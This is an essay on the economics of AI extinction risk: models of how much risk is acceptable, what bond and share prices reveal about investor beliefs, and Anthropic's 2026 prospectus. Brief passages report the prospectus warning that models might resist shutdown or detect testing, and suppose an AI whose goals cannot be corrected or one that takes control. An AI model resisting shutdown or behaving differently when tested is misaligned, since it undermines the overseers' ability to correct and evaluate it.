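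### A one-off gamble

Suppose AI will either kill everyone at once or permanently multiply everyone's consumption tenfold. To compare the two outcomes, economists give each year of life a utility, a number for how good the year is, with zero for being dead. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a person's annual consumption, and that 1% more consumption adds 0.01 to a year's utility. A year at today's consumption then has a utility of 6.

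With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, and a tenfold rise adds ln 10, or 2.3. Success therefore lifts the score from 6 to 8.3. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival times 8.3 is more than 6, so the largest acceptable risk of extinction is

ln 10 / (6 + ln 10) = 2.3 / 8.3 ≈ 28%

Extra wealth may be worth less than that to people who are already well off. Economists use relative risk aversion to measure how fast its value falls. Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of 1. If it is 2 instead, each doubling of consumption adds half as much to the score as the previous doubling. The score is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A tenfold rise in consumption lifts the score from 6 to 6.9, so the largest acceptable risk is 0.9 / 6.9, or 13%. Because the score always stays below 7, no amount of wealth justifies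 a risk above 1/7.

| What happens to consumption if AI succeeds | Largest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Largest acceptable risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0% | 0% |
| Doubles | 10% | 8% |
| Rises tenfold | 28% | 13% |
| Rises a hundredfold | 43% | 14% |
| Rises without limit | Anything short of 100% | 14% |

The curvature of utility matters so much because extinction would eliminate all 6 points, while wealth can only add to them. If utility keeps rising without limit as people get richer, a large enough gain in wealth outweighs almost any risk of extinction. But if utility levels off, people would be risking a good life for one that is only slightly better.

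Growiec and Prettner (2025) report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that most estimates of risk aversion based on people's choices about work, saving and money are above 1. They also concede that nobody knows whether those choices are very relevant to extinction.

The figure of six comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper by the Stanford economist Charles Jones that *American Economic Review: Insights* published in 2024. Jones starts from American estimates that value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is just over six times an annual consumption of $40,000. His later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts consumption at $56,000, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 times consumption. The acceptable risks would then rise from 28% to 34% and from 13% to 17%, so the figure of six is slightly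 cautious.

### Faster growth and longer lives

Unlike the gamble above, Jones's model assumes that consumption would grow by 2% a year even without AI, and that AI would raise this to 10%. He first asks how long a society should run an AI that carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year of use. Each year of use adds 10% to consumption. A year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction is an expected loss of 6% of consumption, and the society should start. Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and the society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With logarithmic utility that takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%,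 the expected loss is 12% from the start, which exceeds the 10% gain, so the society should never run the AI.

Jones then looks at a risk that people face only once, when they switch the AI on. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200.

| Relative risk aversion | Growth of 10% a year | Same, with the death rate halved | Unlimited consumption at once | Same, with the death rate halved |
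|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a risk aversion of 2, even unlimited wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the earlier ceiling of 1/7, because ordinary growth would eventually have delivered the other half of the gain.

The prospect of longer lives raises the extinction risk worth accepting far more than the prospect of greater wealth does. Each addition to wealth matters less than the one before, so a tenth car adds little for someone who owns nine, but a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Extra years of life also directly offset the years that would be lost to extinction.

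Someone with a risk aversion of 2 who accepts the AI researchers' median estimate of a 10% chance of extinction should therefore refuse the gamble if AI brings only wealth, but take it if AI also doubles the human lifespan. Two people with the same extinction estimate and the same attitude to risk could disagree about building superintelligence because they disagree about how much it would extend life.

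In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and calculates how much to spend on making it less dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person. He assumes that the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%.

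When Jones varies his assumptions at random, the justified spending on reducing AI risk averages more than 8% of GDP. It is at least 1% in most cases, and the exceptions are those where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These figures give no weight to future generations. Nobody knows how much each dollar would reduce the risk, and the result depends heavily on Jones's guess.

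One percent of American output is about $290 billion a year, or two fifths of what four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate that the world spent $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. That spending has grown since, but in January 2026 Jones told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". People who had weighed the danger and accepted it for the benefits would probably pay for more safety than this, because safety would protect those benefits too.

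### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent planner who can raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year only by letting AI take over the main decisions in the economy. If future welfare is discounted by 3% a year, the planner would tolerate an immediate extinction risk of at most 45% with logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), 0.28% with a risk aversion of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2.

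Growiec and Prettner's figure of 0.28% is lower than Jones's mostly because they put a higher value on life. They do not set this value to match what people pay for safety. Their results require today's consumption to be about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum, which for an American would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times yearly consumption. With Jones's value of six times yearly consumption, the same calculation gives a tolerable risk of about 16%. The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that a well-informed person would have to refuse the risk.

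Their work is more useful on dangers that arrive late. An AI might serve people well at first and turn lethal decades later, for example because nobody can correct its goals when circumstances change. If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept AI only if people had at least 196 years left, while the planner with logarithmic utility would require only 42. Both thresholds depend on the same high value of life. Whatever that value is, an AI that passes its first tests could still cause extinction later, so an extinction estimate that covers only the launch is too low for the calculation.

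Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a selfish superintelligence would often gain more by trading with people, or taxing them, than by destroying them. If so, extinction is less likely than losing control. But people who survived and were taxed by a superintelligence would still be displaced, and none of the figures above include a value for that loss.

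### Now, later or never

In Jones's model, society can use the AI or do without it, but cannot wait for safer methods. Jones acknowledges this omission and says his figures would apply once further waiting no longer lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he found that some delay is best under some assumptions.

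Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who helped to write the first race model, has studied waiting in more detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, who will all die fairly soon without a medical revolution. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once lengthens the average life as long as

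(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%.

This limit depends on valuing a year of life after age 1,200 as much as a year in the next decade. Bostrom remarks that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. If each year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, his formula gives a limit of 44%. Without that discount, the limit is 33% if AI adds only 20 years to life. Both limits are still higher than most estimates of extinction risk.

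The 97% figure also depends on the choice being between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows delay, the best time to launch depends on how fast safety research makes progress. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it to 18%, which raises a person's chance of survival by two percentage points. But in Bostrom's model one person in forty dies during that year, and launching at once would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also lowers the chance of survival by about two points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay in this case at eight months. The best delay is more than nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and zero if it starts at 5%.

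These delays are probably too short. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left to live and that 2.5% of them die each year from the start. But he also cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is less than 0.8% of humanity a year. At that rate, his formula gives a delay of about eleven years in the 20% case instead of eight months. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

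Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing the system quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before using it widely. He also warns that a pause might backfire if it came too early, pushed the work towards less careful developers, let computing power build up and cause a sudden leap in capability, or became a permanent ban.

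Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader objected that people would quote it to argue for speed, although it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people are one part of a sensible view, and that he would not defend them as the whole of it. A calculation that favours taking the risk does not settle whether anyone is entitled to impose it on others.

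Waiting may also be impossible if rivals carry on regardless, but a person who accepts the risk only for that reason is describing competition.

### Whose interests count

Old and ill people have the most to gain from an early launch. Suppose again that safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. By Bostrom's formula, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want superintelligence as soon as the risk is below 48%, while someone who expects to live another 60 should wait until it is below 13%. If the risk starts at 20%, the older person would launch today and the younger one would wait about four years. Many older people would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, though, and Bostrom notes that young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake.

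Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk, depending on whether waiting is possible. In Jones's choice between now and never, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings unlimited wealth but doesn't lengthen lives (at a risk aversion of 2). If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because refusing AI would deny longer lives to every future generation.

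The 91% figure is no longer persuasive once people can wait. Later generations would still get the longer lives if AI arrived a few decades late, but they would never be born if it killed their ancestors. For them, the main danger of delay is that something else destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year, a version of Bostrom's formula for humanity as a whole gives a wait of 29 years in the 20% case, by which time the risk is below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed the same two dangers and was surprised at how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also concluded that selfish actors should accept a higher risk.

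All these calculations assume that everyone shares the benefits, but AI's owners and workers may fare very differently. Growiec and Prettner expect people to keep their jobs only while they are cheaper than machines. A worker whose consumption stays the same should refuse any risk, unless AI also lengthens her life. If average consumption rises tenfold but half of humanity gets the whole increase, the acceptable average risk falls from 28% to 20% with logarithmic utility, and from 13% to 7% with a risk aversion of 2.

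One reply is that governments could share the gains, which would benefit poor people most. At a risk aversion of 2, a person living on half the American average should accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise, while a person on twice the average should accept only 6%. Bostrom similarly argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner, because poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. Both arguments depend on the gains reaching poor people, and Bostrom doesn't address who profits in his paper.

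Growiec and Prettner suspect that the decision will fall to a few politicians and chief executives with an unusually high tolerance for this kind of risk. At a risk aversion of 2, someone who already consumes a hundred times the American average should accept at most a 0.13% risk for another tenfold rise in consumption. More wealth for themselves is therefore a poor reason for rich executives to accept the roughly 20% risk that some of them have named. Longer life is a better reason, because by Jones's formula halving the death rate justifies a 25% risk even for someone who has no use for more money.

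## What bond and share prices show about investors' beliefs

If the people who buy AI shares do not believe that AI could kill everyone, their disbelief would explain much of the funding. Share prices are a poor guide to whether they believe it, and bond prices are only somewhat better, even though investors lose money when they misjudge the future.

### Why extinction drops out of an investor's choice

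Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that AI causes extinction, a 40% chance that people survive but an AI company's share becomes worthless, and a 50% chance that people survive and the share pays five times its price. She can buy the share or keep her money in cash. Both are useless to her if humanity goes extinct, so only the other outcomes matter to her choice. If people survive, the share pays about 2.8 times its price on average, so she should buy it unless she is very averse to losing money.

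An investor who put the chance of extinction much higher, at 55%, would do the same. With the other two chances reduced in proportion, to 20% and 25%, the share would still pay survivors an average of 2.8 times its price.

Refusing to buy the share would not make her safer, because one small buyer cannot change the 10% risk. Somebody else would own the share, and the company would carry on. If all investors refused, AI companies would run short of money and the risk might fall, but no investor can decide for the others.

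Andrews and Farboodi (2025) generalize this argument in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*. They show that the ratio of the prices of any two assets that pay out on the same future date depends only on what investors expect if money still has value by then. Money would lose its value if everyone were dead or if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody needed to pay.

Extinction does not always cancel out completely. It may be most likely in the futures where AI becomes extremely powerful, which are also the ones where AI companies would earn the most. Suppose the 10% comes entirely out of the cases in which the share would have paid. An investor who stopped believing in extinction would then raise her estimate of the chance of success from 50% to 60%, and the average payoff would rise from 2.8 to 3 times the price. Her fear therefore lowers the share's value to her by about 7%,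 which would be hard to detect in shares that can move that much in a week.

### The interest-rate argument

The danger of extinction affects whether people spend money now or save it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected either explosive growth or extinction would drive up long-term interest rates. Somebody who lends money for 30 years gives up spending today. The repayment is worth less to her if she thinks she may be dead by then, or that AI will make her rich anyway. She therefore wants more interest before she will lend, and people who share her expectations want to borrow more.

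In standard theory, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

impatience + yearly chance of extinction + risk aversion × growth of consumption − an allowance for uncertainty

The allowance reflects the extra saving people do as a precaution when they are unsure of their future income. With a risk aversion of 1, the rise in growth from 2% to 10% a year in Jones's calculations would add eight percentage points to interest rates. Hubinger's estimate of at least a 10% chance of extinction within a decade is about 1% a year, which would add about one point. The same 10% spread over the rest of the century would add only 0.14 points, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves interest rates. A fear of extinction would therefore be detectable in interest rates only if investors thought the danger was large and fairly close.

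In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either investors thought such powerful AI was unlikely in that period or the market was badly wrong. A Mercatus Center interview recorded in March 2026, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, discussed why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth still had not shown up in interest rates.

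Yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current price, have since risen. In September 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% for the first time since 2023. The Standard's *Wall Street ends down, calls for AI slowdown pummel chipmakers* (2026) attributes the rise to inflation, heavy borrowing by companies and the government, and worries about the public finances. Some of that corporate borrowing pays for data centres, so AI may be pushing up interest rates because it is expensive to build. High rates also can't show whether investors are hopeful or fearful about AI, since either would raise them.

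The link between growth and interest rates is disputed. Andrews and Farboodi note that Chow and colleagues found higher real rates in countries with higher growth, while several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth is "not really one thing". If growth brings new products as well as more of the old ones, people may want to save up for the new ones. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 50 years of life in 2045 has a strong reason to save today.

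### Bond yields when new models come out

Andrews and Farboodi avoid some of these problems by looking at how yields change when news about AI arrives. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities (the time until a bond is repaid) and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

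Other news also moves bonds, and 30 dates is a small sample, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether chance could explain the result. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around those dates, correcting for having tested many bonds at once. In the window from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after, random dates would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the figure is 13%, which is too high to rule out chance. In another test, they kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. The corresponding figures were 8% and 15%.

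The evidence becomes stronger when Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases by how forecasts changed around them. Users of the website Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will arrive, and their median date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, for which the corresponding figures from random dates are 0.7% and 4%. The result holds when they leave out any one release, but leaving out some combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant.

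Investors in government bonds seem to respond to AI, but yields fell on average around the release of new AI models. If investors had thought a better model brought explosive growth or extinction closer, yields should have risen. In the simplest economic model that Andrews and Farboodi use, the average release led investors to lower either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points (at a risk aversion of 2) or their estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited plenty by 0.098 points.

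If fading expectations of extinction or plenty were the whole explanation, the 30 releases together would have lowered the yearly chance investors gave those outcomes by 2.9 percentage points. Unless other news was raising it in the meantime, that chance must have started at 2.9% or more, which adds up to nearly 60% over 30 years. It is hard to believe bond investors thought this in 2022. Andrews and Farboodi have a separate reason to reject the explanation. A change in the chance of extinction should affect ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds of the same maturity equally, but their relative prices also shifted at maturities of about nine years and longer.

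Other economists have explained the falling yields without assuming that investors became gloomier about growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's account of his mechanism, the gains go to people who own risky assets, while people who buy safe bonds may end up poorer and therefore want to save. Ricardo Caballero argues that rich households save a larger share of their money, so if AI makes them richer still, they have more savings to put into bonds.

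Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that good news about AI improves the US government's finances and makes its debt safer. If so, insuring against a US default should also become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this around the releases. They conclude that they cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations with their data. Most of these explanations require only that investors believe AI will change who earns what, not that they have a view about extinction.

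*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) adds a further complication. Most of the models in the original study were closed, meaning that their developers keep control of them. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download, modify and run, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones. The change across all 47 was roughly zero.

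Open and closed models use much the same technology, so beliefs about what AI will do to humanity cannot easily explain the difference. Investors might fear open models more because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one, though open models are usually less capable. Yields might equally rise because companies borrow to build their own systems on top of open models. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the Metaculus forecasts forward and releases that pushed them back. This conflicts with the strongest result in Andrews and Farboodi's paper, but either pattern could be a coincidence because there are so few releases to study.

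### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some people may buy AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who fear losing their livelihoods to it. In the model, each year brings a small chance of a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves ordinary investors' share of it, so their own consumption falls by a quarter. The leap also more than triples AI companies' dividends, while other companies' dividends rise by a fifth. With a risk aversion of 4, the investors value an extra dollar about three times as much after the leap as before it. AI shares would therefore work like insurance, paying out when the investors most needed the money.

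Stakes in private AI companies would be better insurance, but ordinary investors cannot buy them, so they bid up AI shares on the stock market instead. If the yearly chance of a leap is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividend and other shares 13.3 times. At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the two are almost equal, at 10.4 and 9.8. If one leap in five kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times the dividend, because the insurance is useful only if investors survive.

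AI agents wrote most of this paper under Chen's direction. He gave them a page-and-a-half outline and a set of tests to pass, chose the best of five drafts and corrected a handful of errors by hand. He reports an error in the proposition that investors who cannot insure themselves may want to block AI development even when it would make society richer overall. The proposition holds only if extinction is left out. This error does not affect the share prices he calculates, but his assumptions about the leap do. His calculation shows that fear of AI could double the price of AI shares, but not that it has done so.

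There is some evidence against a large effect. If people bought these shares as insurance, news that AI was advancing faster should raise their price. Andrews and Farboodi found no reliable change in the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia around model releases, though they could have missed one because share prices fluctuate so much. Chen's idea still matters for judging whether investors disbelieve the warnings, because it means a person could own AI shares and vote to ban AI without contradicting herself.

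### The call to slow down in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. AI shares fell around the world when markets opened on Monday. But *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that more shares rose than fell in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives figures by industry.

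| Shares | Change on 14 September 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | Choe |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | −5.9% | The Standard |
| Nvidia | −3.4% | The Standard |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | −1.7% | Xinhua |
| The S&P 500 as a whole | −0.5% | The Standard |
| Communication services companies in the S&P 500 | +2.8% | Xinhua |
| The software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday | +4% to +7.4% | The Standard |

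This suggests that investors expected companies to buy fewer chips. Software shares had been falling because investors feared competition from AI companies, so a slowdown in AI would be good for software companies. An analyst in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026) worried about who would pay for the data centres if the race slowed, since the debts and leases would remain.

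The losses did not last. Nvidia fell from about $218 before the call to about $211 at the close on the Monday, going by figures in International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*, but was at $230 by 29 September, according to NDTV Profit's *Chips Signal Wall Street Recovery?*. Chip shares fell much further that autumn for more common reasons. CNA's *US chip stocks rise after steepest weekly selloff in months* reports that the Philadelphia index lost 11.4% in one week of October, when investors worried about inflation and doubted that spending on AI would pay off.

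It is hard to tell how much of the fall on 14 September the call caused. OpenAI had just postponed its own share sale, which was bad news for SoftBank in particular. Oil prices were rising, and traders expected the US central bank to raise interest rates two days later. *KI-Aktien wie Micron, NVIDIA, AMD und Co. erholen sich* cites an analyst who blamed bond yields and geopolitics and had found no cancelled chip orders. The call was also a single event, whereas Andrews and Farboodi could average over 30 releases and compare them with thousands of random dates.

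Even if the call caused the whole fall, investors may not have changed their minds much. If a binding slowdown would halve Nvidia's value, a 3.4% drop means they thought one about seven percentage points more likely than before. A pause might also do the industry much less damage than that. Analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) pointed out that existing models could keep serving customers, and one, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, thought a pause would not slow growth much. An investor could agree with Amodei's warning and still buy Nvidia shares if she expected companies to keep buying chips.

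### What prices can say about disbelief

High AI share prices are not evidence that the buyers disbelieve the warnings. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would pay nearly as much for the shares as someone who puts it at zero, and someone who fears for their job might pay more.

The low long-term interest rates of early 2023 are better evidence of disbelief, because they suggest that bond investors did not then expect AI to transform the world within a few decades, for good or ill. But that was before most of the current spending, and people who buy government bonds are not necessarily the ones who finance AI.

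Investors who do fear extinction also have little reason to trade on it. One of them could bet that bond prices will fall, but even if she were right about extinction, she would profit only if other investors came to share her fear while there was still time to spend the money. A well-informed minority could therefore be convinced of the danger for years and barely affect prices.

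## What company filings and investors' own words show

Prices don't reveal investors' reasons, but company documents and interviews sometimes do. The fullest record comes from Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, when the company asked the public for money while warning that technology like its own might endanger humanity.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and later set a price range of $70–78 a share. Strong demand let it charge $83 and sell about 980 million shares instead of 825 million, according to The Tech Portal. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most on record, and six technology companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Trading opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. At that price the company was worth about $2 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue.

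Reuters described a draft in September, so buyers had plenty of time to read the warnings. Anthropic's expected valuation fell from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion before the sale, but Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* links the fall to slower growth and cheaper competitors.

### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic's 335-page prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, which describe what could hurt its investors. SpaceX, which owns xAI, had 38 pages of them in a prospectus of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warned that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni (2026) point out in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that few public companies,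 if any, had told investors that their technology might cause human extinction. Anthropic also said that its models might try to "resist shutdown", and that it struggles to judge their safety because they may notice when it is testing them.

Much of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus covers ordinary problems, such as losing staff, running short of computing power or facing local opposition to data centres. Anthropic also presents many of the more unusual dangers as threats to its own business. For example, if its models improve too fast for its safety measures, it expects accidents, new regulation and a damaged reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the prospectus in detail on his blog thezvi, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot".

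American law requires companies to disclose such risks, and the disclosures also protect them from lawsuits, according to CNA's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*. Listing a risk does not mean the company expects it to happen. Including one takes little effort, whereas leaving out a danger that senior employees discuss in public could help shareholders who later sue. Before the prospectus appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question of how the lawyers would word "a doozy of a risk factor".

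The length of a risk section is therefore a poor measure of how much a company's leaders fear AI. Musk has put the chance of extinction as high as 20%, yet the risk section of his company SpaceX is less than half as long as Anthropic's, even though it also has to cover rockets and satellites. The AI risks that Reuters picked out of it include investigations into sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, which could cause the company to lose access to some markets, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*.

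The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus cover an unusual subject in routine legal language. The key sentence is conditional and gives no probability, and careful lawyers could have written it whether or not anyone at Anthropic believed in the danger. The prospectus is more reliable on debts, revenue and voting rights, because investors can check those against contracts and accounts, and a company that misstates them can face heavy penalties.

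### What Anthropic has to pay for

Anthropic told investors that its revenue depends on new models. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier, according to Wang and Soni. More than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports. If Anthropic released nothing for half a year, it would keep some of that revenue, because customers could still use the older models. But many customers can leave at any time, and a rival's newer model would give them a reason to.

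Anthropic's costs are much harder to reduce. By November it had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and the buildings and equipment that go with it. Of this, $69.8 billion falls due within a year, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, all of which the coming year's payments would use up. The $131.8 billion it held in cash and short-term investments at the end of September would cover those payments for a while, but the rest of the commitments make sense only if sales keep growing fast. In the prospectus, Anthropic concedes that such investments "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance", as quoted in The Nation's *The Gospel According to Anthropic*.

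The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts at roughly $500 billion in October. Of that, Anthropic owes $114.5 billion to Google and $120.5 billion to a SpaceX subsidiary, a total of about $235 billion to groups that build competing models.

If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would lose customers while still owing the same payments. A rule that applied to every company would prevent the loss of customers but leave the payments in place. The contracts therefore give Anthropic a financial reason to resist even a strict limit that applied to everyone. Amodei has called for a coordinated slowdown anyway, which is some evidence that money isn't the only influence on his position, although the call has little effect on Anthropic's finances until a government imposes a slowdown.

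Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a refusal to act alone on pacing. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but wants the whole industry to adopt the rest of its proposals together. Mowshowitz also finds that the business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, the development that worries Hubinger most, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company told investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei published his essay on pacing.

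The competition explanation predicts this. But a company that mainly wanted to grow could say and do the same things, because offering to stop "only if everyone else does" is convenient if it would rather not stop.

The prospectus gives no figure for safety spending. Anthropic had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July, according to Wang and Soni. One week may not be typical, and the figure leaves out safety researchers' pay. Anthropic told investors that the returns on safety research are uncertain and that this research competes for money with computing power and salaries.

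The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes Anthropic's argument that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, and its warning that more powerful AI is more likely to behave dangerously. Both could be true if researchers can only learn to control powerful systems by studying them. But by this argument, the company never has a reason to stop, however dangerous the systems become.

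### Who can make Anthropic slow down

Anthropic has arranged its shares so that investors cannot run it.

| Who | What they hold | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | One Class F share, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including shareholder proposals and the election of three directors |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Who fills the other four of the seven seats on the board |
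| Buyers of ordinary shares | Class A shares with one vote each | Nothing that the founders oppose, since all Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote |

Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Each founder also owns ordinary shares carrying about 1.6% of the total vote, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, which leaves everyone else with less than 39%. The arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company. Control of SpaceX is even tighter. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Musk alone can decide any matter that needs shareholders' approval, because he owns special shares with ten votes each.

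Ordinary shareholders who think Anthropic is moving too fast or too cautiously can complain or sell. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires its directors to weigh investors' interests against a wider good. It warns buyers that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. The sale still set a record, though nobody can tell what investors would have paid without the duty.

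Anthropic's leaders therefore cannot blame shareholders' votes if they keep developing AI. Investors still have influence, because a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and to pay employees in shares. Nearly all of Anthropic's 5,300 employees are now millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*, and stopping would reduce their wealth.

The founders also have fortunes at stake. Amodei kept about 237 million shares and options, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price. He and the other founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which greatly reduces what they stand to gain personally, but they may still want the shares they give away to rise in value.

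The trust is the only other body with real power over the company. Its trustees choose a majority of the board, and their special share gives them no stake in the profits. But thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Nobody knows what would happen if the directors it chose tried to stop a model that the founders wanted to release.

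### What investors say about extinction

In September 2026 an Axios reporter asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit-rating company S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. He said "No" and explained that the question doesn't usually come up in meetings. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, was "far less worried about AI ending humanity" than about security or operational failures like the faulty update that wiped out a good part of CrowdStrike's market value. Both are quoted in Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*.

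Both men said that extinction does not enter their work, though neither said that AI is safe. They have little professional reason to consider extinction, because it would ruin cautious and reckless investors alike. By contrast, a failure like CrowdStrike's hurts some shareholders and spares others, so an analyst who sees it coming can make money.

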